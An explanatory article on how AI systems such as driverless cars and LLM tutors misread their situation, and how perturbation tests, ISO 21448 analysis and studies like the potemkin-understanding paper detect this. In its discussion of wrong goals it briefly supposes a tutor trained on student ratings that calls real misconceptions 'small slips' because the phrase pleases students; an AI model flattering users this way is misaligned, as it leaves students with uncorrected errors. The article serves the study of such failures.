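# How AI systems in use misunderstand their situation, and how such failures are found

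## What it means for a system to misunderstand its situation

AI systems now drive passengers through city traffic, tutor students, answer medical questions and operate other software. Some of their failures also occur in older machines, such as a dead sensor or a crashed program. Another kind is harder to see because every part works, but the system acts on a mistaken view of its situation. Engineers, education researchers and accident investigators look for these failures before release, during use and after something has gone wrong. They need a shared definition to count such failures or to say that a repair has removed one.

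In one invented case, a driverless car comes up behind six cars waiting at a red light on a two-way city street. Its sensors detect the red light and all six cars, including their positions, sizes and lit brake lights. But the software labels the cars as parked, so the driverless car pulls out across the centre line to pass them.

In the other case, an AI tutor asks a student which is larger, 0.4 or 0.35, and the student picks 0.35 "because 35 is more than 4". Two exercises earlier, the same student ranked 0.48 above 0.6. The tutor calls the answer a small slip, asks the student to look more carefully, and moves on. But the student has a misconception, a stable wrong rule that treats the digits after the decimal point as a whole number, and will keep applying it until somebody notices.

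Nothing in the car was broken, and the red light was in plain view. The tutor's input included the student's own explanation. Both cases are comprehension failures, in which a system acts on a wrong reading of its situation although the information needed for a right one was available and no component was broken. If the car had labelled the queue as parked but was about to turn off before reaching it, the wrong label would not have affected its driving and so would not count as a comprehension failure, though an engineer would still want to know about it.

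A system's reading is what it takes its situation to be, as shown by its behaviour, its logs or its stated answer. Using the term does not imply that machines understand things as people do, a question researchers dispute. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a National Academies study of people and AI systems working together, similarly explains in a footnote that "self-awareness" in an AI system means only the ability to track its own performance and does not imply consciousness. An investigator can check whether a log entry records a car as parked without first deciding what, if anything, the machine knows.

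### From input to action

An automated driving system (ADS) is the software and sensors that drive a vehicle without a human driver within set limits. According to the trade magazine Autonomous Vehicle International, it steers, accelerates, slows down, and operates the lights and signals. The road-vehicle standard ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) models such systems as sensing, planning and acting.

In the sensing step, cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) deliver raw data, and trained networks turn the data into a list of objects, each with a type, a position, a speed and usually a confidence value. The planning software predicts how those objects will move and picks a manoeuvre and a path. Controllers then turn the path into steering and braking. Each step relies on the output of earlier ones, so a planner that receives a list of six parked cars is working normally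 when it goes round them, even if the list is wrong. Designers may have the later steps ignore values with low confidence, but this doesn't catch wrong values with high confidence. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2019), the forerunner of the current standard, therefore singles these out as something the design has to allow for.

Not every ADS separates these steps. Some developers train one network to do most of the processing from camera images to a driving path. The car's logs may then contain no "parked" label, in which case an investigator has to infer from the car's behavior how the system interpreted the situation.

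Every ADS short of full automation also has operating limits, which engineers call its "operational design domain". These are the roads, weather and other conditions in which it is approved to work. In June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The law firm Sidley says the draft rules require manufacturers to describe these limits by geography, road type and condition, speed limit, weather, light and the other road users a vehicle will meet. Governments have six months to block one part of the package, the draft regulation on approving such vehicles, which the Secretary-General received on 28 July (United Nations, 2026).

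A queue at a red light is well within any city car's operating limits, so the maker can't excuse a failure there by saying the car was outside them. Fog is harder, because a car approved only for clear weather has to recognize that the weather is no longer clear, and it can get that wrong. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) calls for an acceptably safe response when an unforeseen event suddenly takes a vehicle outside its operating limits. Remote assistance, in which a person elsewhere advises the car without steering it, is common in confusing situations. ISO includes that advice in the standard's scope wherever it can lead to a hazard, which is sensible, since a bad answer from the adviser can give the car a wrong reading it didn't have before.

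Current AI tutors run on a large language model (LLM), a network trained on text to predict and produce language. *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022) describes how developers train the network to predict hidden parts of enormous amounts of text from the web and books. The result is a complex statistical model of how words and phrases go together, which developers can train further so that its answers better match what users want.

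To make a tutor, a company puts software around the model. Before each reply, the software assembles one long text containing instructions to behave as a tutor, the exercise, perhaps a worked solution, and the conversation so far. The model then produces its reply a fragment at a time, with each fragment depending on everything before it. It may not diagnose the student in a separate step. In the decimal case, the words "small slip" may be the only evidence anyone can inspect of how the tutor interpreted the student's work. Designers can have the model write out a diagnosis first, which gives a reviewer something to check, although the reply may not follow from it. Anything the software leaves out of the assembled text is unavailable to the model for that reply.

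### Four failures that look similar

The definition excludes four other kinds of failure because they need different remedies. Replacing a camera, for example, doesn't fix a system that misreads a queue. One question helps to identify each kind.

| What went wrong | Question to ask | In the car | In the tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| A broken part | Did every part do what its makers specified? | A camera fails and the lane ahead goes blank | A software error cuts the student's message in half |
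| Missing information | Could a competent person have got it right from the same input? | A lorry hides the traffic light and most of the queue | The student gives a bare answer, with no reason and no earlier work |
| A wrong goal | With a correct reading, would the system have done the same thing? | The car registers a queue and passes it anyway to save time | The tutor identifies the misconception but moves on, because its instructions put finished exercises first |
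| Poor execution | Was the chosen action right, and only the carrying-out wrong? | The car decides to stop behind the queue and brakes too late | The tutor sets out to correct the rule and makes an arithmetic error in its explanation |

For a comprehension failure the answers, from top to bottom, are yes, yes, no and no.

None of the four distinctions is sharp. Whether a part is broken depends on what was specified, and nobody writes down what a parked car looks like. Engineers train a network on labelled examples and set a target for its accuracy, and a network that mislabels one queue in ten thousand may be well within that target. One could call the error a defect present in every copy of the software. ISO says that the shortcomings its standard covers could be interpreted as systematic faults, but it keeps the two apart because they call for different measures. That reason is practical,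 but it is good enough, because checking the code against its specification will not reveal the misread queue.

Availability of information is a matter of degree. ISO notes that any vehicle or human driver perceives an incomplete and possibly erroneous projection of the true scene. Requiring complete information would therefore excuse every failure, which is why the definition compares the system with a competent person. Information that the system lacked but could easily have got is harder to classify. For example, a student's bare answer doesn't show a tutor how the student reached it, but the tutor can ask. If a competent teacher would have asked and the system didn't, it seems fair to count this as a comprehension failure, because the system took the student's meaning to be clear when it was not. Someone who reads the definition strictly could reasonably disagree.

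It is hard to tell whether a trained system has the wrong goal or has misread its situation, because training shapes both. Suppose students gave good ratings to tutors who called their mistakes slips, and a developer trained an AI tutor on those ratings. The tutor might say "small slip" because it misreads the work or because the phrase pleases students, and the transcript would look the same either way. A rough check is to give the same model the same work outside the lesson and ask only for a diagnosis. A correct diagnosis suggests that the goal is at fault.

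An error in execution, such as braking too late, may happen because a car treated a wet road as dry. ISO's definition of a scene includes the vehicle's own condition, down to tyre pressure. By that definition, a car that misjudges its own grip has misunderstood its situation, and the late braking is only the result of that mistake.

### Endsley's three levels

Research on how people misread situations began well before driverless cars. Its most widely used scheme comes from Mica Endsley, a human-factors researcher whose early studies concerned military pilots. In 1988, Endsley defined situation awareness as having three levels: perceiving the elements in one's surroundings, comprehending what they mean, and projecting what they will do next. *Toward a theory of situation awareness in dynamic systems* (Endsley, 1995) presents the full theory and connects the levels to decision making. A fair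 amount of evidence supports the idea in people. The National Academies cite a later review by Endsley that found 47 studies in which situation awareness predicted performance.

In the street example, the elements are six stationary cars, their brake lights and a red traffic light. Comprehension means recognizing the cars as a queue. Projection means expecting the queue to move off when the light changes, which would leave an overtaking car stranded on the wrong side of the road, facing oncoming traffic. The driverless car perceived the elements correctly but failed at comprehension because it took the queue for parked cars. Its projection failed as a result, since it expected the cars to stay where they were.

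For the tutor, the elements are the answer 0.35, the reason the student gave, and the earlier mistake with 0.48 and 0.6. Comprehension is seeing the whole-number rule behind them. Projection is forecasting that the student will rank 0.125 above 0.3, and will also rank 0.75 above 0.5, a correct answer from faulty reasoning. The tutor can use this forecast to check the diagnosis, because neither pattern would be expected if the mistake were a slip.

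Endsley also classified the errors that occur at each level, and researchers in other fields have used this classification. *Situation awareness errors in anesthesia and critical care*, a study of 200 reported incidents, lists the errors. At the level of perception, data may be unavailable, hard to make out, unmonitored, misperceived or forgotten. Comprehension can fail because a person has an incomplete or wrong mental model or relies too much on default values. Projection can fail because the person has a poor mental model or extends the current trend too far.

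Several of these entries fit machines rather well. A stationary car near the kerb is usually parked, and a single wrong answer is often a slip, so both systems in the examples may have fallen back on a default that the evidence contradicted. The list also shows that "comprehension failure" is wider than Endsley's middle level. A network that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle in a good camera image makes an error of perception in Endsley's scheme, but the error still meets the definition because the information was there, nothing was broken, and the reading was wrong. Only the entry for unavailable data clearly falls outside the definition.

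Endsley answered critics of the scheme in *Situation Awareness Misconceptions and Misunderstandings*, arguing that their objections rest on misreadings of the model. The paper also reviews several rival accounts, including "distributed" situation awareness, which locates awareness in a whole network of people and equipment instead of one head. This account has some force for a driverless car with a remote adviser, where neither party may have the full picture. Still, the levels can be used to sort errors even if they are not a true theory of the mind, let alone of a neural network. We can ask which part of an LLM's reading of its situation was wrong without assuming that it perceives first and comprehends afterwards.

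### ISO 21448 and hazards without faults

ISO 26262, the car industry's older standard for malfunctioning electronic systems, assumes that a vehicle's intended function is safe and covers hardware and software faults that make the vehicle depart from that function. That assumption fails for systems that depend on sensing their surroundings. ISO's introduction to ISO 21448 says that hazardous behaviour can arise "despite these systems being free from the faults" that ISO 26262 addresses. The causes it gives are an inability to perceive the environment correctly, a lack of robustness to varying conditions, and unexpected behaviour from decision-making algorithms, which it says matter especially in systems that use machine learning. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023), a paper on analysing such errors, also finds that ISO 26262 does not sufficiently cover the shortcomings of AI components, while ISO 21448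 explicitly includes them.

ISO defines "safety of the intended functionality" as the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by functional insufficiencies. A functional insufficiency is either a gap in the specification or a limit on what the technology can do. It stays harmless until a specific feature of the scene, called a triggering condition, activates it. In ISO's example, an emergency braking system on a highway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes hard. The weak classifier is the insufficiency, and the circumstances that led to the mistake are the triggering condition.

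In the queue example, the triggering condition might be that the cars stood unusually close to the kerb, with the light a long way off. The insufficiency could be a network that distinguishes queues from parked cars poorly, or a specification that never required the distinction. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) gives a similar case, in which a system cannot handle an uncommon road sign because no one put the sign in its specification. The component then wrongly outputs "parked", and the vehicle behaves hazardously by crossing the centre line. Harm also requires another factor, such as an oncoming driver who cannot stop in time. ISO also allows for insufficiencies that are dangerous only in combination. Here, the wrong label alone would not have been enough to send the vehicle across the line if the planner had compared it with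 the lit brake lights.

ISO 21448 covers comprehension failures on the road, but it also covers other kinds of failure. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025) describes test scenarios aimed at insufficiencies in perception, planning and execution. ISO's own examples of technical limits include short sensor range and limited actuation, which would count as missing information and poor execution under the questions above. The standard also covers foreseeable misuse by a human driver. Using published ISO 21448 analyses to count misreadings will therefore give too high a number. The standard also does little to clarify what it means to misunderstand a situation, because its scope rests on "situational awareness", which ISO defines only as "understanding of the situation".

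More usefully, it sorts driving scenarios into a grid by whether the developers know about them and whether the system handles them safely.

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Known to the developers | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| Unknown to the developers | Area 4 | Area 3 |

These labels come from the 2019 text; accounts of the current edition use "hazardous" instead of "unsafe" for scenarios. At the start of development, areas 2 and 3 may be too large. Every hazardous scenario that the developers discover moves from area 3 to area 2, and they then try to move it to area 1 by improving the function or restricting its use. For the misread queue, they could retrain the network on more queues. They could also forbid the car to overtake stationary vehicles near a traffic light, but this cruder solution would sometimes leave it stuck behind a parked van. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge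 Case Scenarios* (2026) applies the same sequence in simulation. When a generated layout makes the navigation software violate a safety boundary, the program flags an area 3 scenario, which engineers then work on moving to area 1.

Developers can test known unsafe scenarios directly. They cannot list the unknown ones, so according to *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024), they have to show through statistical testing that the risk from them is low enough. The chance of meeting a dangerous combination of scenario and triggering condition is the chance of the scenario multiplied by the chance of the condition in that scenario. The paper warns that using the condition's overall frequency instead can give a badly wrong result, because the scenario and the condition tend to occur together. For example, long queues are rare in driving overall but common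 at traffic lights in rush hour, where mistaking a queue for parked cars does the most damage.

The argument that area 3 is small is therefore the weakest part of any safety case built on the grid. Under the 2019 text, developers need only shrink area 3 as far as an acceptable level of effort allows. Scenarios can also move between areas. Retraining a network to recognise queues may change how it labels delivery vans, so a scenario that was safe last month can become unsafe without anyone knowing. The catalogue entry for ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022) marks the standard for revision, so the details may change.

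ISO 21448 applies only to road vehicles, so using its grid for tutoring is an analogy, though a helpful one up to a point. A developer can list the misconceptions that a tutor recognises and those it is known to miss, and can be sure that some students will have wrong rules on neither list. Such unknown failures are harder to discover in tutoring than in driving. A car that misreads a queue of traffic may brake hard, block a junction or hit something, and any of these can bring the case to its maker's attention. If a student finishes a lesson still believing that 0.35 is larger than 0.4, the tutor's records show only that the student completed the exercise.

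## Testing by changing the case and watching the response

Before release, developers usually score a system on a fixed set of cases with known answers. A high score can mislead them if some cue in those cases tends to accompany the right answer. Suppose a driving network labels every stationary car near the kerb as parked and ignores brake lights. If 95% of such cars in the test images are parked, the network scores 95% on them, and it will do about as well on further images from the same streets. But it will mislabel every car queuing near the kerb. An AI tutor can likewise appear to assess a student's reasoning when it only checks the final answer.

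In the early 1900s a Berlin horse called Clever Hans seemed to do sums, tapping out the answers with a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that the horse failed when the questioner did not know the answer. It had been responding to small, involuntary movements that people made when the taps reached the right number. Machine-learning researchers call the equivalent in trained networks shortcut learning, a term Robert Geirhos and colleagues popularized in a 2020 paper.

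Pfungst kept the sums the same and changed only what the questioner knew. In a perturbation test, the tester similarly changes one feature of a case and checks whether the response correctly changes or stays the same. Inspecting a network's internals can sometimes show which cue it uses, but a perturbation test needs only inputs and outputs, so outsiders can run it on a system whose maker keeps the internals secret.

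Language researchers took up the method around 2020 in two lines of work, contrast sets and counterfactually augmented data. *MamaBench* (Adewuyi, Sotome and colleagues, 2026) credits them with showing that accurate language models relied on surface cues. Software engineers have a related technique, metamorphic testing, for programs whose correct output is hard to establish. The tester checks for an expected relationship between two outputs instead of checking either against a known answer (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026, *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*). For example, a tester who doesn't know how fast a car should approach a junction can still check that repainting the car ahead doesn't change its speed of approach.

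### Building and scoring pairs

The tester first chooses a feature that should decide how the system interprets a scene. If the queue of six cars is on a street where a bend hides the traffic light, the lit brake lights are the main sign that the cars are waiting. The tester then builds pairs of scenes that differ only in whether the brake lights are on. The label should change from "queue" to "parked" when the lights are off.

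In a second set of pairs, only something irrelevant changes, such as the colour of the cars, so the label should stay the same. Both sets are necessary because a network that never changes its label would pass every colour pair, and one that reacts to any edit could do well on the brake-light pairs.

*Medical large language models are easily distracted* (2025) added irrelevant material to questions from MedQA, a standard set of medical exam questions, and gave them to 29 models. Accuracy fell, and models with higher scores on the original questions tended to lose more. This may partly be because a model that already gets most questions wrong has few correct answers to lose.

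Testers most easily go wrong in scoring. They have to score each original and its variant as a pair, because separate accuracy figures don't show how often the system gets both right. Suppose a system gets 90 of 100 original cases right and 90 of their 100 variants right. If the ten errors in each set fall in the same ten pairs, the system gets both cases right in 90 pairs. If they all fall in different pairs, that number drops to 80. In general, with accuracy *a* on the originals and *b* on the variants, the share of pairs with both right lies between *a* + *b* − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) and the smaller of *a* and *b*. At 70% and 70%, the range is 40% to 70%.

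Adewuyi and colleagues did this for diagnosis. Three clinicians wrote 217 pairs of first-person accounts by mothers or parents, changing as few details as they could to make a different diagnosis correct. One set-up, the older model GPT-4o with five retrieved passages of reference text, gave these results:

| | Altered case right | Altered case wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Base case right** | 94 | 61 |
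| **Base case wrong** | 36 | 26 |

GPT-4o got 71% of the base cases and 60% of the altered cases right, but it got both right in only 43% of pairs. It got the altered case right 61% of the time when it had the base case right and 58% of the time when it had the base case wrong, so success on one case barely predicted success on the other. A model that could distinguish the two conditions would probably show a stronger link.

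Newer models did better. GPT-5.4 got 77% of base cases and 58% of pairs right, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 82% and 61%. Adewuyi and colleagues conclude from such gaps that ordinary accuracy greatly overstates competence, but part of the gap arises because a pair gives a system two chances to make a mistake. A system that erred at random on 18% of cases would get only 67% of pairs right. Comparing error rates is fairer. When it got the base case right, Claude Sonnet 4.6 got the altered case wrong 26% of the time, compared with an error rate of 18% on base cases. For GPT-5.4, the difference was small (26% against 23%). Another LLM, Claude Opus 4.5, graded the answers, so some of the errors may be the grader's.

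The kind of mistake the system makes on the altered case also matters. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *MedEinst*, take the pairs where the system diagnoses the original case correctly, and define the "bias trap rate" as the share in which it repeats that diagnosis for the altered case. Adewuyi and colleagues use the same name but count any wrong diagnosis. The narrower count is better evidence of a comprehension failure, because a repeated diagnosis suggests that the decisive detail had no effect. If the system gives a new but wrong diagnosis, it may have registered the detail but lacked the medical knowledge to interpret it.

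The cause may lie outside the model. Many medical systems first look up reference text that resembles the patient's account. When two accounts differ in only one detail, the lookup returns nearly the same text for both. Adewuyi and colleagues added a separate search for poorly covered details, along with instructions on how to reason. With both changes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 65% of pairs right, up from 61%.

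### Altered medical questions

A change meant to be relevant must actually be relevant, and testers can misjudge this. Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, edited medical exam questions automatically, for example by swapping "acute" and "chronic" or adding a negation. One edit turned a question about preventing acute mountain sickness into one about chronic mountain sickness. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, kept reasoning about the acute illness and gave the same answer.

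An unchanged answer was usually not an error. Two clinicians reviewed 197 edited questions and judged the original answer still defensible in 98.5% of them. Xu and colleagues had expected this difficulty and also checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned the new detail. Across the eleven models whose reasoning they could read, 72.9% of the edits changed neither the reasoning nor the answer. This suggests inattention, though a doctor might also skip a word that doesn't affect the answer. Most of these models were small or old, so the result is a poor guide to current ones.

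Expert checking reduces the problem but is expensive. Chen and colleagues had an LLM generate 5,383 diagnosis pairs from an existing set of patient cases and kept a pair only if at least two of three judging models accepted the new diagnosis. Four physicians then examined 1,500 of the pairs and found 96.1% valid.

In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) kept the patient cases in 100 MedQA questions the same but replaced each correct option with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice in 68 of the questions, and the team dropped the rest. Six models, told to reason step by step, answered both versions of the 68 questions. Since the medicine was the same, a model that had worked out the correct answer should have noticed that it was missing from the list.

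All six models did worse on the altered questions. The right-hand column uses the range given earlier because the published accuracy figures do not show which pairs a model got fully right.

| Model | Original right, of 68 | Altered right, of 68 | Pairs fully right |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63 | 57 | 52 to 57 |
| o3-mini | 65 | 54 | 51 to 54 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 55 | 29 | 16 to 29 |

The other three models lost 18, 23 and 25 questions. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, both trained to reason at length before answering, lost the fewest. Bedi and colleagues take the losses as a sign that models match familiar patterns instead of reasoning about the patient.

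Another possible explanation is that a model trained on exams may have learned to pick the best of the specific options, because in most exams one of them is right. This is also a shortcut, but it concerns exams more than medicine, where doctors aren't given a list of options. People may also find "none" harder to choose, since it means confidently rejecting every alternative, but the study has no human comparison to test this.

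Newer results are mixed. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) also included questions with no correct option and found that accuracy dropped substantially for nearly every model. *From Small to Large* (2026) tested whether fourteen current models had simply memorised medical questions. The strongest could reconstruct a quarter of the questions from the answer choices alone, but their accuracy stayed high on the questions they could not reconstruct. Memorisation therefore doesn't explain the high scores, although a model could still use a shortcut on a question it had never seen.

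### Potemkin understanding

A tester can also keep a concept fixed and change the task. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, asked models to define a concept and then to use it. They first explain why examiners can trust human exams, which cover only a tiny fraction of the possible questions about a subject: people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who believes that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get haikus wrong in the same way every time, so a few well-chosen questions will expose the mistake.

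The paper states this formally. Let *X* be all the pieces of text relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and examples. An interpretation is a function *f* that marks each piece of text as valid (1) or invalid (0), and *f*\* is the correct interpretation. *F*ₕ is the set of interpretations that people can have. A keystone set *S* is a minimal set of items from *X* such that every incorrect interpretation in *F*ₕ differs from *f*\* on at least one of them, so a person who marks every item in *S* correctly must have the correct interpretation.

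LLMs have their own set of possible interpretations, *F*ₗ. The paper shows that a keystone test is valid for LLMs if *F*ₗ = *F*ₕ. (It would be enough for *F*ₕ to contain every interpretation in *F*ₗ.) If a model can misunderstand a concept in a way that no person does, it may answer all of *S* correctly and still have the wrong interpretation. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the sham villages of Russian legend. A potemkin is any item that such a model gets wrong.

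The logic is sound, but it doesn't show how often models behave like this. To find out, the team tested seven models on 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, such as slant rhyme, 9 ideas from game theory, and 11 psychological biases. The team used a correct definition as the keystone. The models then had to classify whether examples fit the concept, generate an example under set constraints, and edit an example so that it did or didn't fit.

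The potemkin rate is the share of these later questions that a model gets wrong, given that it defined the concept correctly:

potemkin rate = 1 − accuracy on the task, given a correct definition

The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. For classification, where guessing gets half the answers right, the team doubled the error rate so that 1 means no better than chance. The table undoes this doubling so that every column shows the percentage of wrong answers.

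| Model | Classify | Generate | Edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 | 29% | 43% | 36% |
| Claude-3.5 | 25% | 23% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 27% | 38% | 35% |
| Gemini-2.0 | 27% | 41% | 43% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29% | 38% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 24% | 39% | 52% |
| Qwen2-VL | 33% | 62% | 52% |
| Overall | 28% | 40% | 40% |

In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. When asked to complete a poem in that scheme, it supplied "soft" to rhyme with "out". It then correctly said that the two words do not rhyme.

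The team tested separately for self-contradiction, to see whether models had a consistent but wrong idea of a concept or conflicting ideas. Nine models each produced five true and five false examples of every concept. Each model then judged, in a fresh query, whether its own example was an instance of the concept. Overall, the models contradicted themselves in about 11% of cases, with GPT-4o doing so in 32% and the reasoning model o3-mini in fewer than 2%. The paper doubles the overall rate to give a score of 0.22.

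A further automatic test began with general-knowledge exam questions that a model had answered correctly. The model wrote five related questions for each, answered them, and graded its own answers. It also graded versions of those answers that it had been told to alter by adding a subtle error. Its grades differed from the expected grades 31% of the time, or 0.62 after doubling. Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound, because the test misses cases where a model wrongly approves its own mistake. But some disagreements could have other causes, such as an ambiguous question or a "subtle error" that left the answer correct.

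#### Objections

A post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that students often memorise definitions they can't apply. If so, a definition is not a keystone even for people, and the observed failures may not be unique to machines. The post also complains that the study has no human baseline and that doubling inflates the rates. The complaint about doubling is only partly right, because the paper doubled only the classification rates. The post halves all three columns, so its figures of about 20% for generating and editing are too low. The post's author still doubts that people would fail as often as the models did.

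To examine whether one definition was enough, Mancoridis and colleagues simulated a stricter keystone that also required correct classifications. They measured how often a model that passed it then answered ten more such questions correctly. In the conference version of the paper, this measure rises from 0.19 with the definition alone to 0.40 with four extra questions. The paper calls the increase modest, but the measure more than doubled, so adding questions does seem to help, although passing the stricter test is still far from a guarantee that a model will answer further questions correctly.

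Another problem is that errors on these tasks may not show a failure of comprehension. In the rhyming example, GPT-4o had the rule right and could identify that its words broke it, which by the definition used here looks more like poor execution. Classification tests a model's reading more directly, but its reference labels are partly open to dispute. The examples of psychological bias came from 40 Reddit posts, which psychologists labelled by majority vote. Claude-3.5 made no errors when generating or editing examples of these biases, but it disagreed with the labels on 31% of the posts. Some of that disagreement may reflect uncertainty about what the posts show.

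#### Newer models

All the models in the potemkin study are now old, and no one seems to have published a repeat with 2026 models. The closest study is the follow-up by Mancoridis and Hitzig, which covers ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model produced something with a given property and then judged whether its output had that property. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models averaged 0.89 when asked for a valid example of a concept and 0.67 when asked for an invalid one. The potemkin study's 2025 self-contradiction score of 0.22 corresponds to 0.78 on this scale, midway between those two averages. The two studies used different concepts and a different mix of models, but the comparison gives no clear sign of progress.

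Their other finding makes self-contradiction harder to use as a safety test. The models that agreed with themselves more also repeated more of the medical mistakes that clinicians had documented in earlier models, even after the analysis allowed for medical exam scores. This pattern comes from comparing only ten models, and within a single model, consistency on a concept did not predict mistakes on that concept. Still, a model that firmly holds a wrong idea would plausibly approve its own errors, so agreement is weak evidence that a reading is right, though a contradiction does show that something is wrong.

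Other tests suggest that recent models can still state a rule without applying it. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro imaginary worlds with altered physical laws. When a model failed, it typically named the altered law correctly but then calculated with a relation from ordinary physics. *ConceptARC at Scale* (2026) used puzzles that require a model to infer a rule from examples and apply it to new cases. Models passed on fewer rules when they had to get more new cases right for each rule, so a single correct answer often overstated a model's grasp of the rule. These puzzle results come from models with downloadable weights, which trail the best closed models.

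### Varying driving scenarios in simulation

In a driving simulator, engineers can build pairs far faster than clinicians can write them. They usually start with a description in words, such as "the car comes up behind a queue at a red light". They then set a range for each quantity that can vary: the number of waiting cars, their distance from the kerb, the distance to the traffic light, and the height of the sun. Choosing one value from each range gives a specific scenario the simulator can run.

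Running every combination soon becomes impractical, since six features with five settings each give 5⁶, or 15,625, combinations. Engineers can instead choose the runs so that every pair of settings from different features occurs at least once, which here takes only 25 runs. This catches any failure that always follows from one setting or from two in combination. It can miss failures that need three, because any three features have 125 combinations of settings and 25 runs cover at most a fifth of them. If the network misreads a queue only when the cars are close to the kerb, the traffic light is far off and low sun washes out the brake lights, 25 runs may well miss the failure.

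After a run fails, engineers can look for where the label changes by moving the queue away from the kerb in small steps and keeping everything else the same. If the label changes from "parked" to "queue" at, say, 40 centimetres, they repeat the series with the brake lights off. If it still changes at 40 centimetres, the brake lights did not affect it, and the engineers have found a shortcut.

Search programs can automate this by using each result to choose the next run, often favouring scenarios close to a collision. They find failures quickly, but because they concentrate on difficult cases, the share of failed runs overstates how often the car would fail on the road. To estimate the real rate, engineers have to weight each scenario by how often it occurs in traffic.

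The simulator's input to the car's software limits what a test can find. Some simulators give the planner a list of correctly labelled objects. They run fast and can reveal bad planning, but they skip the step at which a network would mistake the queue for parked cars. Testing that step requires a simulator that generates camera images and lidar data. A network may respond differently to generated images than to real ones, so engineers need to confirm important results on a test track or with recorded data.

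Recordings of real drives are more lifelike, and engineers can alter one object in them and replay the scene. But if the change makes the car brake where it originally drove on, the recorded traffic behind it will not react. The simulator then has to control the other vehicles, and the result depends on how well it imitates real drivers.

### Features nobody thought to vary

All these tests depend on someone choosing which feature to change. In Adewuyi and colleagues' study, clinicians changed symptoms, severity, risk factors, timing and accompanying illnesses. A model that misreads a patient's dialect or a mistranslated word could pass all of their pairs. Adding more pairs of the same kinds would make the score more precise but still wouldn't test for those errors.

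Programs that generate scenarios automatically, like the one in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, can produce layouts that no engineer has listed, but they can only combine objects and behaviours that the simulator contains. Engineers who vary kerb distance, brake lights and the position of the traffic light might never model a queue at a closed level crossing, where drivers have switched off their engines and taken their feet off the brakes. These cars look parked until the barrier rises, because there is no traffic light and no brake light is lit.

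## Testing whether an AI tutor has understood the student

Engineers can check a driving network's label against the street. A tutor is harder to test because it has to identify what the student is thinking, and the student's answers and explanations are only evidence of that. To make testing manageable, testers divide the tutor's work into parts they can score separately.

### Noticing, identifying and responding

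When a student makes a mistake, a tutor has to notice it, identify the idea behind it, and choose a response. *Towards Pedagogically Aligned LLM Tutors for Math Mistake Remediation* (2026) lists similar criteria for people who compare tutors' replies. A strong reply identifies a mistake, focuses on the core misconception, and guides the student step by step without giving away the solution. It also doesn't invent errors in correct work.

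A tutor can fail at any one of these and manage the other two. Suppose the student with the whole-number rule for decimals picks 0.75 over 0.5 "because 75 is more than 5", and the tutor praises the answer. The tutor has missed the error in the student's reasoning, although it might identify the rule and teach against it well if someone pointed to the explanation.

When the same student picks 0.35 over 0.4, the tutor might notice the error but assume the student misread the question. If it then asks the student to place both numbers on a number line, the reply is still good, because it would help whether the student misread the question or applied the whole-number rule. Or the tutor might correctly identify the whole-number rule but only tell the student that 0.4 is larger, so the student copies down the answer and keeps using the rule.

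If the student's work contained enough evidence of the error, a tutor that fails to notice or identify it has failed to understand the student. If the tutor diagnoses the error correctly but replies badly, the cause is usually wrong goals or poor execution. The number line also shows that a reply can work for a student whom the tutor has misread, so a student's progress is weak evidence that the tutor understood.

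### The correct answer trap

Errors in a student's reasoning are hardest to notice when the answer is right. *Catching The Correct Answer Trap* (Imran and Bulathwela, 2026) examines 20,964 student responses to 15 questions on Eedi, a mathematics platform used in UK schools. Each included the student's explanation, and expert raters had judged the reasoning. About 60% of the responses had a correct answer and sound reasoning, and 38% had a wrong answer and a visible misconception. In the remaining 343, or 1.6%, the answer was correct but the reasoning was flawed. A program that only checked answers would miss all 343 and still classify 98.4% of the responses correctly.

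One of the questions was (−8) − (−5). A student reasons that 8 minus 5 is 3 and that the negatives make the answer −3, which is correct. To see why, take any two positive numbers *a* and *b*:

(−*a*) − (−*b*) = −*a* + *b* = −(*a* − *b*)

The student's rule for (−*a*) − (−*b*) is to subtract the smaller of *a* and *b* from the larger and put a minus sign in front. If *a* is larger, this gives the right answer, −(*a* − *b*). If *a* is smaller, the right answer is positive, but the rule still gives a negative one. For (−5) − (−8), the student would answer −3 instead of 3.

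This question produced 138 of the 343 cases. Another 107 came from a question asking for *A* in *A*/10 = 9/15, so the two questions accounted for 71%. Imran and Bulathwela say that students could reach the right value, 6, by spotting that 9 − 3 = 6 or by cross-multiplying mechanically. Cross-multiplying is a valid method, so some of these labels depend on how much understanding the raters expected a student to show. Comparing decimals produced only 16 cases. The equation 2*y* = 24 produced almost none, because no common mistake gives 12.

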